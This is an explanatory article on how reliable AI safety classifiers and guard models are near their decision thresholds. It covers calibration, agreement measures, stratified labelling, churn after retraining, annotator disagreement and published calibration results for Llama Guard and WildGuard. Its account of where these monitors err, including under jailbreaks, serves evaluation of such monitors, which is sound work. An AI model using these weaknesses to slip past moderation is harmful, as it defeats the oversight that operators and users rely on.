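# How reliable safety classifiers are near their decision thresholds, and whether the thresholds hold after retraining

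## Decision thresholds and how agreement is measured near them

A safety classifier is a trained model that scores text for harmfulness. Companies that run chatbots and other AI systems apply these classifiers to users' messages, the system's responses, or both, and they block or review any text whose score reaches a set value, called the decision threshold. Developers usually judge a classifier by its agreement with a reference standard across a whole test set. The standard is in most cases human judgements under a written policy. Most texts in such a set are easy to classify, but operators also have to act on the hard ones. They therefore need to know how often the classifier is right about texts that score close to the threshold, and whether the threshold still works the same way after someone retrains the classifier or replaces the language model it works with.

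### From a score to a flag

Suppose a chatbot has answered a question about mixing household chemicals, and a classifier has to decide whether the user may see the answer. Many current classifiers are guard models, meaning language models that developers have fine-tuned or prompted to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out how a number comes out of such a model. Just before the guard model produces its verdict, it assigns a raw value (a logit, written z) to every word it could produce next. The software keeps only the logits of the two verdict words and rescales them so that they add up to one:

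s = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

The classifier gives each answer a score s, flags the answer if s is at or above the threshold t, and otherwise lets it pass. A probe is a small, usually linear classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text. It computes its score differently but compares it with t in the same way. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, along with a true-or-false flag. Developers can ignore the flag and apply their own thresholds to the scores.

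In practice t is often 0.5 by default. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, argues that this habit is frequently a mistake: two fine-tuned guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, did best at a threshold of around 0.1. Decision theory offers a more principled choice. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the rule that one should pick the verdict with the lowest expected cost. If a text is harmful with probability s, flagging it costs (1 − s) × C(FP) on average, where C(FP) is the cost of flagging a harmless text. Letting it pass costs s × C(FN), where C(FN) is the cost of missing a harmful one. Flagging is therefore the cheaper option once s exceeds

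t = C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN)).

*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, so the threshold is 4/5 = 0.8. If a miss is instead nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.1.

The rule assumes that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of harm. Silva Filho and colleagues define a calibrated classifier as one for which P(Y = + | f(X) = s) = s at every score s, so 70% of all texts that score 0.7 are harmful. Checking this requires many texts with similar scores, because any single text is either harmful or not. Calibration also depends on the population of texts as well as the classifier. Someone who calibrates a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, then deploys it where only one text in a hundred is harmful, would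 have to raise a threshold of 0.5 to 0.99 for it to still correspond to a 50% chance of harm.

### What the common measures capture

Several measures describe a classifier at its threshold. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Together, the two rates form the operating point. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful.

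Overall agreement, the share of texts on which the classifier matches the reference standard, can be high while recall is low. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) tested a deliberately crude filter that removes comments containing any of ten keywords. They ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was right on nearly 95% of the comments, compared with 94.1% for a rule that removes nothing, but it found only 33% of the toxic ones.

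Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement p(o) with the agreement p(e) that two raters would reach by chance if each kept its own rate of saying "harmful":

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it can rank two datasets differently from raw agreement. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports how often its reference labels matched human labels on two public safety datasets. Raw agreement was higher on WildGuardMix than on PKU-SafeRLHF (92.98% against 91.95%), but kappa was lower (0.766 against 0.838). Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 70% on WildGuardMix and about 50% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

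AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it measures only ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold. If a developer halved every score, AUROC would not change, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag almost nothing. Two classifiers with the same AUROC can also differ in how well their decisions agree with human labels. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with a judge built on GPT-4o-mini. On answers written by GPT-3.5, the two ranked harmful responses equally well by AUROC, but Jev's kappa with human labels was 0.668, against 0.790 for the judge. Choosing the best possible threshold in hindsight raised Jev's kappa only to 0.688.

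The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts verdicts into bins by stated confidence, then averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its actual accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the texts. If 3% of texts score near the threshold and their scores are off by 20 points, they add only 0.006 to the total. A classifier can therefore have a low expected calibration error and still give bad probabilities near the threshold, where errors can most easily change the verdict. Good ranking does not guarantee good probabilities either, as *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) points out for guard models, several of which state far more confidence than their accuracy supports.

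### Why agreement falls near the threshold

If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, a share s of the texts that score s are harmful. Flagging a text that scores s is therefore right with probability s, and passing it is right with probability 1 − s. The classifier flags texts that score above its threshold t and passes those that score below it, so its verdicts are right with probability about t just above the threshold and about 1 − t just below it. At t = 0.5, verdicts on both sides are right about half the time.

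No training procedure removes this effect while keeping the scores calibrated. A better classifier leaves fewer texts near the threshold, because it finds more evidence in each text and can score more of them closer to 0 or 1. On the texts that remain near the threshold, it agrees with the reference standard no more often than a worse classifier does.

When one kind of error is much worse than the other, the threshold is far from 0.5 and the consequences are less intuitive. With t = 0.1, nine out of ten texts flagged just above the threshold are harmless. An auditor who sampled those flags might conclude that the classifier was broken, but it would be working correctly if missing a harmful text is nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one. With t = 0.8, four out of five texts that pass just below the threshold are harmful. Pooling the two sides hides both results, because in a narrow band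 with equal numbers of texts above and below the threshold, the pooled agreement is (t + 1 − t)/2, which is 50% for any t, and kappa is zero. Near-threshold agreement is therefore much more informative when an evaluator reports it separately for flagged and unflagged texts.

Measurements on real systems show the same pattern. When Guo and colleagues kept only the half of Jev's decisions whose scores were furthest from 0.5, median accuracy across their benchmarks rose from 0.793 to 0.933. If we treat these medians as averages, which is only an approximation, the discarded half was right about 65% of the time. In *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a study of guard models for images and text, five annotators judged which item was riskier in each of 600 pairs. Their agreement with the model's ordering rose sharply as the gap between the two scores grew, and pairs with similar scores remained ambiguous.

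### A worked example

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier with a threshold of t = 0.5 scores 10,000 outputs. Of these, 9,000 score 0.02, 700 score 0.95, and 300 score between 0.4 and 0.6. Half of those 300 average 0.45 and the other half average 0.55. The table gives expected counts, so some are fractions.

| Score | Outputs | Harmful | Verdict | Verdicts that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9,000 | 180 | pass | 8,820 |
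| 0.45 (average) | 150 | 67.5 | pass | 82.5 |
| 0.55 (average) | 150 | 82.5 | flag | 82.5 |
| 0.95 | 700 | 665 | flag | 665 |
| All | 10,000 | 995 | 850 flags | 9,650 |

The classifier agrees with the reference standard on 96.5% of outputs overall, with a kappa of about 0.79, which most evaluators would consider good. Its true-positive rate is 75%, its false-positive rate is 1.1%, and its AUROC, with ties counted as half, is about 0.90. Among the 300 outputs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, it agrees with the reference standard on 165, or 55%, with a kappa of about 0.10.

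The band holds 3% of the outputs but 135 of the 350 errors (39%). Most of the harmful outputs that the classifier misses are outside the band. The 9,000 outputs that score 0.02 are rarely harmful, but there are so many that they include 180 harmful ones, more than twice as many as the classifier misses in the band. Improving the classifier near the threshold would not catch these.

### Sampling by score band

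Labels cost money, so an evaluator will rarely have all 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 contains about 30 outputs from the band. If agreement on those 30 is 55%, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 30), or 9 points, and the 95% interval extends about 18 points either way, from 37% to 73%. The classifier could therefore be worse than a coin flip or quite good. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way by random sampling would take about 12,700 labels, but there are only 10,000 outputs.

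The remedy is to sort the outputs into bands (strata) by score, which requires no labels, and choose how many to label in each band. The labeled sample then no longer resembles the traffic, so the overall accuracy estimate must be reweighted. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives this estimate as the sum of W(k) × A(k) over all bands, where A(k) is the accuracy measured in band k and W(k) is that band's share of all outputs. The variance of the estimate is the sum of W(k)² times the variance of A(k).

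In the example, 1,000 labels might be split into 600 for the low scores, 200 for the high ones and 200 for the band. Raw agreement in this sample would be 88.8%, which is too low because the band is overrepresented. Weighting each group by its actual share gives the correct value, 0.90 × 98% + 0.07 × 95% + 0.03 × 55% = 96.5%. Uncertainty in the band falls from 18 points either way to about 7, and the interval for overall agreement also narrows slightly, from 1.14 points either way to 1.05.

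Wei and colleagues used simulations to study how to draw the bands and divide the labels among them. They wanted to estimate the rate of toxic comments among those their keyword filter had let through, and used a second classifier to sort these comments into bands. Bands with equal numbers of comments worked better than bands of equal width. To divide the labels, they recommend a pilot that labels a few comments in every band to estimate how mixed each band is, then using the remaining labels where the mixture is greatest. Good choices reduced the labelling effort by up to half, while poor ones did no better than random sampling, and too many bands wasted labels on the pilot. A bad second classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because humans still supply every label.

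Reweighting can make the overall estimate sensitive to individual errors. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a way for non-specialists to build image classifiers, considers the same design with ten score buckets but chooses the unweighted version, because the bucket from 0 to 0.1 is so large that its weight becomes extreme. This objection has some force, because in the example each label among the low scores represents 15 outputs, and a single unexpected error there moves the overall estimate by 0.15 points. However, an unweighted figure does not describe any population on which a classifier is deployed, so it can be used to compare two classifiers on one fixed set but not to state how often either is right.

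Sampling can also be uneven within each band. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) draws items with a probability that rises with a proxy for error, such as the classifier's uncertainty, then divides each result by how over-represented that item was. The paper tests this method on six datasets, none of them about safety. On a set of handwritten digits with an error rate of about 1%, random sampling of 100 items had a mean squared error nearly nine times as large as the method's. The gains depend on the proxy. On another set of digits, importance sampling without bands beat the combined method, and the paper proves that the combined method can do worse than plain sampling by band if the proxy is lower where errors are more common. This is a concern for a safety classifier that makes confident mistakes, because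 sampling by its uncertainty would direct labels away from those errors.

### Three kinds of retraining

Operators regularly replace one version of a classifier with another. The basic measure of what changes is churn, the share of texts whose verdict differs between the two versions. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, but is otherwise hard to predict from accuracy. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) give the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate and a successor that is 91% accurate. Churn is 1% if the successor fixes some old errors and makes no new ones, and 19% if the two versions make their errors on entirely different texts.

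The mildest kind of retraining keeps the data, policy and architecture the same and changes only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values and the order in which it sees its training examples. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained image classifiers several times and found that runs on the ImageNet dataset, all about 76% accurate, disagreed on 15% of images. On a smaller dataset, they fixed the starting values and the data order and trained on ordinary processors, which reduced this disagreement, called churn, to zero. On graphics processors, the same precautions left 3.7% churn because the hardware does not add numbers in a fixed order. These are older image models, so the percentages may not carry over to text classifiers, but the same kinds of randomness affect their training too.

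A second kind of retraining uses new data or a new policy. New data may shift the scores of whole topics, and it may change the share of harmful examples in training, which changes calibration across all topics. A new policy also changes the reference standard, so some verdicts should change, and churn alone is no longer evidence of instability. Watson-Daniels and colleagues distinguish the effect of new data from the existence of many equally good models for the same data, but they find that the texts on which such models disagree often include most of those whose verdict flips after a data update. A developer could therefore train a few near-equivalent versions before an update to get a rough list of the verdicts at risk of changing.

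The third kind changes the language model underlying the classifier. For a guard model, this means fine-tuning or prompting a different base model. For a probe, it means the monitored model has been updated, so the activations the probe reads no longer mean the same thing. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced that a version built on GPT-4o, with newly calibrated scores, was replacing the earlier moderation model. The new version was more accurate, but developers who had tuned a threshold to the old scores could not be sure it would fit the new ones. OpenAI's current guide tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that policies relying on the category scores may need recalibration, meaning a new threshold or a remapping of the scores. A frozen threshold is one that the operator leaves unchanged despite such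 an upgrade.

### How small shifts change verdicts

A verdict flips only if the score crosses the threshold. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove more generally that two models can disagree on an input only if their predicted probabilities differ by more than the smaller of the two models' confidence margins. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, the score has to move by more than the distance between 0.5 and the closer of the two scores. Small changes in score can therefore flip verdicts only on texts near the threshold.

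The number of changed verdicts is therefore roughly the density of scores at the threshold multiplied by the size of the shift. If the 300 band outputs in the example are evenly spread from 0.4 to 0.6, their density is 1,500 per unit of score, and a shift of 0.02 changes 1,500 × 0.02 = 30 verdicts. That is 0.3% of all outputs and 10% of the band. A small change in a guard model's logits can produce such a shift, because the score depends only on the difference between its two logits. A change of 0.08 in that difference moves a score of 0.5 by 0.02, but moves a score of 0.95 by less than 0.004.

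The effect of the 30 changes depends on their direction. If every score rises by 0.02, all 30 are new flags. Since these outputs scored just under 0.5, about 15 are harmful and 15 are not, so false positives rise by 15%, from about 102 to 118. Overall agreement barely changes, because the classifier was right about the harmless outputs before and is right about the harmful ones now. If instead half of the scores rise by 0.02 and half fall, as one might expect from a new seed, about 15 outputs gain a flag and 15 lose one. The total stays at 850 flags and both rates barely change, so an operator who watches only those numbers will miss the 30 changed decisions, though the affected users will notice them.

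The rule also shows that the threshold's position matters as much as the size of the shift. At t = 0.75, the example has no outputs nearby, so a shift of 0.02 changes no decisions. At t = 0.03, an upward shift of 0.02 would flag all 9,000 low-scoring outputs. This is an extreme case, because real scores do not all fall on a single value, but a threshold set very low to catch almost all harmful texts does tend to fall where many harmless texts score.

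### Telling expected disagreement from a defect

An agreement of 55% near the threshold is alarming only if the classifier's scores imply it should be higher. The evaluator can compute the expected agreement by averaging over the texts in the band, using s for each text the classifier flagged and 1 − s for each text it did not. In the example this gives 55%. Observed agreement is suspicious if it falls below that figure by more than sampling error allows. An observed 45% would be grounds for suspicion with 200 labels in the band, but not with 30.

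Small samples can make even a perfectly calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of weather forecasts from 1920 in which it rained on 8 of the 15 occasions when the forecaster had put the chance at 40 to 49%. The gap looks like 8 points, but with 15 forecasts chance alone produces gaps of up to 25. Guo and colleagues account for this in their test of Jev by comparing the median calibration error within a benchmark, 0.168, with the 0.074 expected under perfect calibration rather than with zero. The error exceeded the 95th percentile of what chance would produce on 24 of 31 benchmarks, so the miscalibration was real. They trace it to base rates, since Jev ranked texts well but its average probability missed the actual share of failures by a median of 12.5 points.

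The test can miss this type of fault if the evaluator pools both sides of the threshold. Suppose the scores in the example's band all run 0.2 too low, so that outputs scoring 0.45 are harmful 65% of the time and those scoring 0.55 are harmful 75% of the time. The classifier is then right about 35% of the outputs it passes and 75% of those it flags. The pooled agreement is 55%, the same as for perfect calibration. When the sides are measured separately, agreement on the unflagged side is 20 points below the expected 55%, and 100 labels on that side are enough to detect the gap. The remedy is to lower the threshold or remap the scores. A shortfall on both sides is harder to interpret, because the scores may carry less information than they appear to, or the labels may be unreliable, since human labellers disagree most about borderline texts.

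## Human labels for borderline outputs

When a classifier's output near the threshold differs from the human label, either may be wrong. The label records only what a few people decided, though evaluators usually treat it as the right answer. The less those people agree with one another, the less evaluators can conclude from the classifier's score against their labels.

### Who labelled WildGuardMix

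*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training and testing guard models. Its test set contains 1,725 prompt-response pairs. For each pair, three annotators from the crowd-work site Prolific independently judged whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was a refusal and whether the response was harmful. They could also answer "unsure". All annotators had agreed with the researchers at least 80% of the time on a screening task. The majority answer became the label, and the researchers dropped items on which no two annotators agreed. They then ran GPT-4 on the set and inspected by hand every item where its answer differed from the majority answer.

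Agreement was moderate. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.50 for harmful responses, and 0.72 for refusals. If half of the prompt labels were "harmful" and nobody answered "unsure", a kappa of 0.55 would mean that any two annotators agreed on 77.5% of prompts, and that about a third of prompts split two to one, close enough for one changed vote to reverse the label. If a quarter of the response labels were "harmful", about 28% of responses would split this way.

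The GPT-4 check catches only mistakes that GPT-4 does not share, so it favours classifiers that resemble GPT-4. WildGuard, the guard model that Rao and colleagues trained, is probably one of these, because most labels in its training data (about 87,000 items) are machine-made. In an audit of 500 training items, GPT-4's labels matched the human majority 92% of the time for harmful prompts and 82% for harmful responses. *Aegis2.0* (2025), another safety dataset, relies even more on machine labels. Three language models voted on whether each response was safe, and the developers chose those three because their votes correlated best with WildGuard's labels. A guard model trained on WildGuard's data therefore has an advantage when tested against the response labels in *Aegis2.0*.

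### Relabelling the uncertain band

The most direct evidence on borderline items comes from Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix's English training data, averaged their scores on the remaining prompts, and selected prompts that averaged between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students then labelled these prompts without seeing the original labels.

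The students' labels matched the original labels on 72.5% of the borderline prompts, about 20 points below the 92% in the earlier audit. The label changed from safe to harmful on 15.2% of the prompts and from harmful to safe on 12.3%. Part of the gap comes from the method, since the audit used the majority label of three people and most of the borderline prompts were labeled by a single student. The gap is still large, and a classifier's agreement with the original labels on borderline prompts would be hard to interpret.

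At least two students labelled each of 225 prompts, and their kappa with one another was 0.55, the same as for prompts in the whole WildGuardMix test set, although one would have expected less agreement in the band. The comparison is rough, because the students had discussed a shared pilot set and the test set also contains many disguised requests. But in about 40% of the paired judgements, both students chose "completely harmful" or both chose "completely safe". Many prompts that are hard for a classifier are therefore clear to people, and low agreement between the classifier and people on those prompts is due to the classifier's errors.

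Most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the four-point scale, which Ferrao and colleagues find reassuring. However, the boundary between safe and harmful lies between two neighbouring points, "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful", so a small disagreement there still reverses the verdict. The new labels do seem better than the originals. Training on them, with the same prompts, raised the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 0.800 to 0.811.

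Other recent papers report similar amounts of disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that when language models annotated BeaverTails, a set of labelled chatbot answers, each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of samples. The paper predicts more disagreement among human annotators. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o's safety judgements and human ones in South Asian languages, rising to 0.67 when near misses received partial credit. The paper concludes that many of the differences come from borderline cases, but the small rise suggests that near misses explain only a modest part of them.

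### Noise, or a difference over policy

One view is that these disagreements are noise. People get tired and misread things, but if their mistakes are independent and each person is right more often than not, adding votes makes the majority more reliable. If each labeller is right about a borderline text 70% of the time, a majority vote of three labellers is right 78% of the time, a vote of five 84%, and a vote of eleven 92%. On this view, WildGuardMix has too few votes per item near the boundary, and a developer should spend the labelling budget on more votes for those items.

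The other view is that people disagree because they hold different standards. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that trying to minimise disagreement is an oversimplification, because disagreement can come from the annotator, the data or the context. If so, collecting more labels for each output would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not remove it.

Annotation rules differ in how they settle borderline cases, which supports this second view. The two annotators in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) labelled ambiguous statements as non-harmful and called this the conservative choice. Annotators in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) also had instructions to be conservative, but for them this meant scoring a borderline response in the middle, "suspicious"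 part of a ten-point scale, where a disagreement can trigger a second review.

Such choices have large effects. The Aegis-Guard developers, who built an earlier pair of guard models, labeled ambiguous texts "Needs Caution". The strict version counts these texts as harmful, and the permissive version counts them as harmless. Rao and colleagues used each version to filter a chatbot's conversations. With the strict version, 12.4% of harmful jailbreak prompts succeeded and the chatbot refused 16.0% of benign ones. With the permissive version, the figures were 32.7% and 3.6%. An operator could not settle which version to use by collecting more votes.

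In WildGuardMix, the same annotators judged the same responses but agreed much more about refusal than about harm. Carelessness should have affected both questions. The difference may come from the instructions, which defined several kinds of refusal and compliance in detail but left more about harm to judgement. Refusals may also just be easier to recognise. Asking the same person the same question twice would be a better test, because an annotator who repeats a minority answer probably means it, while contradictory answers are a sign of noise.

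### Scoring a classifier against individuals

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that builds on that test. It mainly covers online comments and misinformation, so its figures are historical and do not measure current guard models. It defines a labeller's stable opinion as the label that person would give most often if they judged the same text many times without remembering earlier answers.

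The method first estimates how often labellers depart from their stable opinions. If a labeller does so with probability p, two answers to the same question will differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

so labellers who contradict themselves 18% of the time depart from their stable opinion 10% of the time. Few datasets repeat every question, so Gordon and colleagues pool texts with similarly divided votes. They also offer an approximation for datasets with no repeated questions.

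The next step removes this noise from the votes. If a share q of the labels are "toxic", the share of people whose stable opinion is "toxic" is

q* = (q − p) / (1 − 2p)

with negative values set to zero and the shares rescaled to add up to one. With p = 0.1, a vote of six to four becomes 62.5% to 37.5%, and a vote of nine to one becomes unanimous. The evaluator then draws at least ten individual opinions per text from these adjusted shares and compares the classifier's verdict with each of them.

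On a toxicity dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, published models reached an AUROC of 0.95 against the majority labels. Gordon and colleagues tested a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label. It would score a perfect 1.0 by the usual method, but its AUROC fell to 0.73 when scored against individual labellers. Labellers on this dataset departed from their stable opinions about 12% of the time. This noise was considerable, but a great deal of disagreement remained after correcting for it. Scores for object recognition and similar tasks needed little adjustment.

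A classifier could exceed the AUROC of 0.73 that Gordon and colleagues present as the upper limit. AUROC measures ranking, and their hypothetical classifier outputs only yes or no. One that scored each comment by the share of people who object to it would rank comments better. The figure does show how often individuals disagree with the majority's verdict. Expertise may not reduce this disagreement much. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

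### What a labeller's agreement limits

In the earlier example, 300 of 10,000 outputs score between 0.4 and 0.6. If a single labeller matches the majority of a large panel on 70% of outputs in this band and on 97% elsewhere, that labeller's overall agreement is 0.03 × 70% + 0.97 × 97% = 96.2%. The classifier agrees with the reference standard on 96.5% of all outputs, so its developer could claim that it performs as well as a person. But within the band it agrees on only 55%, 15 percentage points below the labeller.

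The classifier could agree with the majority on more than 70% of the band, and in principle on all of it. Each labeller has personal quirks, but a classifier trained on thousands of labels from many people can learn what most of them would say.

It is a ceiling on agreement with individuals. If 70% of people hold the majority view on every output in the band, no verdict can satisfy more than 70% of them. This matters when a test set has only one label per output. A classifier that matches the majority on a share m of the band then agrees with the single labels on

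0.7m + 0.3(1 − m) = 0.3 + 0.4m

assuming its mistakes don't depend on who did the labelling. A perfect predictor of the majority scores 70% and a coin flip scores 50%, which leaves 20 points to distinguish excellent from useless. An observed 55% corresponds to m = 62.5%. With 200 labels, the margin of 7 points either way on the observed figure becomes 17 points on m. A score well above 70% would also be a warning, since it would suggest that the classifier had picked up one labeller's habits or had seen the test labels in training.

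The panel must not include the labeller being tested, because that labeller's vote would help decide the majority. If three panel members labelled by flipping coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, so a reported agreement of 70% for a member of such a panel would be worse than chance.

### Dropping the disputed items

Some evaluators avoid these problems by removing items on which labellers disagree. The classifier was right on 165 of the 300 outputs in the band. Suppose 200 of the 300 are removed, including 100 that it got right. It is then right on 65 of the remaining 100. Near-threshold agreement rises from 55% to 65%, and overall agreement from 96.5% to 97.4%, although the classifier hasn't changed. The overall gain is small because the band is a small part of the test set. In a test set built from hard cases, where the band might make up 30% of the outputs, removing two-thirds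 of it in the same way would raise overall agreement from about 85% to 94%.

Filtering out items that raters disagree on can also remove much of the harmful class. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of about 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of raters called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all raters did so for only 1.3%. An evaluator who kept only the unanimous cases would lose about three-quarters of the hate speech and test the classifier on the most blatant examples. Gordon and colleagues object that the filtered items and the people who hold the minority view are still present after deployment.

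Ferrao and colleagues discarded 11.4% of their annotations, mostly because the student had flagged the prompt for removal. Students could flag nonsensical or repeated prompts, which are reasonable to remove, but also prompts that were too ambiguous or that they did not wish to label. The 72.5% match therefore probably overstates agreement on the full band. An evaluator can reduce this problem by reporting how many items were left out and giving separate results for unanimous and divided items.

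### When labels follow something other than harm

Even unanimous labels can be a poor test if something unrelated to harm predicts them. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) audited six benchmarks that pair a picture with a user's request and label the pair safe or unsafe. For example, asking for camera settings to photograph trains is safe above a rail yard and unsafe on the track. For each benchmark, they measured how well the image file's properties alone, or the request without the picture, predicted the label.

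On the chat part of MSSBench, a rule that called every image longer than 640 pixels unsafe was right in 82.3% of 1,200 cases, matching or beating six of the seven commercial models tested. The benchmark's builders had taken the safe images from a standard photograph collection and the unsafe ones from the web, where the images were larger. On HoliSafe, the best of fourteen open models reached an AUROC of 0.914 from the request alone, and seven of the fourteen ranked cases better without the image. In MOSSBench, all 300 items in one part are safe and all 244 in the other are unsafe, so an item's label can be predicted from its part. VSCBench had no such cue.

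A classifier may not use a cue even if the cue predicts the labels. When Barrios and Barrios padded all the MSSBench images to one size, the AUROC of the two best open models fell by only about 0.01. They also released a corrected set of 88 pairs, on which predicting labels from image size does no better than chance, and the models ranked in a different order on this set. Separately, they found that most models rank scenes better than they label them, which concerns the threshold.

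The same kind of check would be useful for text datasets, which often combine several sources. In WildGuardMix's training data, 78% of the prompts taken from older, human-written datasets are benign, so a classifier could use their style to help predict the label. The audit does not establish how often the benchmark labels are wrong, because a single annotator checked only 20 of them, all from MSSBench.

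## Guard models whose stated confidence is unreliable

Even with good labels, an evaluator studying borderline texts first has to find them, usually by taking the texts that score close to the threshold. This works only if the scores roughly match the probability that a text is unsafe. Many guard models give almost every text a score close to 0 or 1, including texts they misclassify.

### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

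Liu and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, tested nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks. Seven benchmarks contain users' prompts, four contain chatbots' responses, and one contains jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past safety measures, together with the responses they produced. The scores came from the logits of the two verdict words, as described earlier. The confidence of a verdict is the probability of the word the model chose, so a score of 0.03 is a "safe" verdict with 97% confidence. The study used 15 confidence bins, and as a formula the expected calibration error is

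ECE = Σ (n(m) / N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

where bin m holds n(m) of the N verdicts, with accuracy acc(m) and average confidence conf(m).

All nine models had average errors above 10%, which Liu and colleagues consider poor. The lowest were 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge, which judges only responses). WildGuard's error on prompts ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% depending on the dataset. Most of the models were overconfident. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100% confidence. This pattern was weaker in MD-Judge and the two Aegis-Guard models.

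Jailbreaks made calibration worse, especially for prompts. Llama Guard 3 had a calibration error of 46.2% on jailbreak prompts and 20.8% on the responses to them. WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% on the same prompts with a calibration error of 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues present as a warning that a good F1 can hide unreliable confidence. Overconfidence can explain at most about 13 points of WildGuard's error, because it cannot add more than the share of wrong verdicts, and an F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of verdicts were wrong. The other 21 points or more would have to come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence.

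Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the response. WildGuard's calibration error was 9.2% for Qwen's responses and 37.3% for Koala's. Each group had only about 60 responses, so chance probably explains part of the gap. Still, an operator who replaces the chatbot but keeps the guard model can't assume that its scores will be as well calibrated as before.

### Llama Guard from one release to the next

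Three of the nine models are successive releases of Meta's Llama Guard, so the study also shows how scores change when a developer retrains a guard model on a new base model. The second row of the table is recalculated from the study's figures. The last two rows give the "unsafe" scores for two prompts, a single space and the word "unsafe".

| | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
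| Calibration error, prompts (7 datasets) | 28.5% | 22.9% | 16.1% |
| The same, without two all-harmful datasets | 19.7% | 20.7% | 19.2% |
| Calibration error, responses (4 datasets) | 22.7% | 23.2% | 24.0% |
| Score of a blank prompt | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Score of the prompt "unsafe" | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Nearly all of the apparent steady improvement in calibration on prompts comes from two datasets in which every prompt is harmful. On such a dataset, the calibration error of a very confident model is close to the share of prompts it misses. The later releases missed fewer plainly harmful prompts, but their confidence was no more reliable than before on the five mixed datasets, and it became slightly less reliable on responses.

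The verdict on the one-word prompt changes between releases even when the threshold stays fixed. At 0.5, the first release flags the prompt and the other two let it pass. At 0.4, the first and third releases flag it and the second lets it pass. A single artificial prompt can't measure churn, but its scores moved much further than the 0.02 shift in the earlier example.

Another test may help explain why calibration on responses did not improve. Liu and colleagues took 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts and replaced every response with a blank, which should always be classified as safe. With harmless prompts, all three releases gave "safe" an average probability of about 63%. With harmful prompts, the average was 29.0% for the first release, 21.5% for the second and 16.4% for the third. The classifications therefore depended partly on the prompt instead of the response, and more so with each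 release. Blank responses are rare in practice, but a polite refusal presents the same difficulty when the prompt is harmful, because it is also a safe response.

Llama Guard 4 came out in 2025, after the study. *Safety Reconstructed* compares it with Llama Guard 3 on seven datasets and finds that Llama Guard 4 has a higher average calibration error (12.7% against 9.5%) and a higher log loss (1.69 against 0.47). Log loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability given to the correct label. It grows without limit as confidence in a wrong verdict approaches certainty, so Llama Guard 4 probably makes more errors with near-total confidence.

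Figures from different studies should not be combined into one trend. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Llama Guard 3 has a calibration error of 13.9% in Liu and colleagues' study and 7.1% in *Safety Reconstructed*. This gap is as large as many of the differences between models, and it may be due to how the two studies prepared the texts and computed the error.

### Guard models of 2025 and 2026

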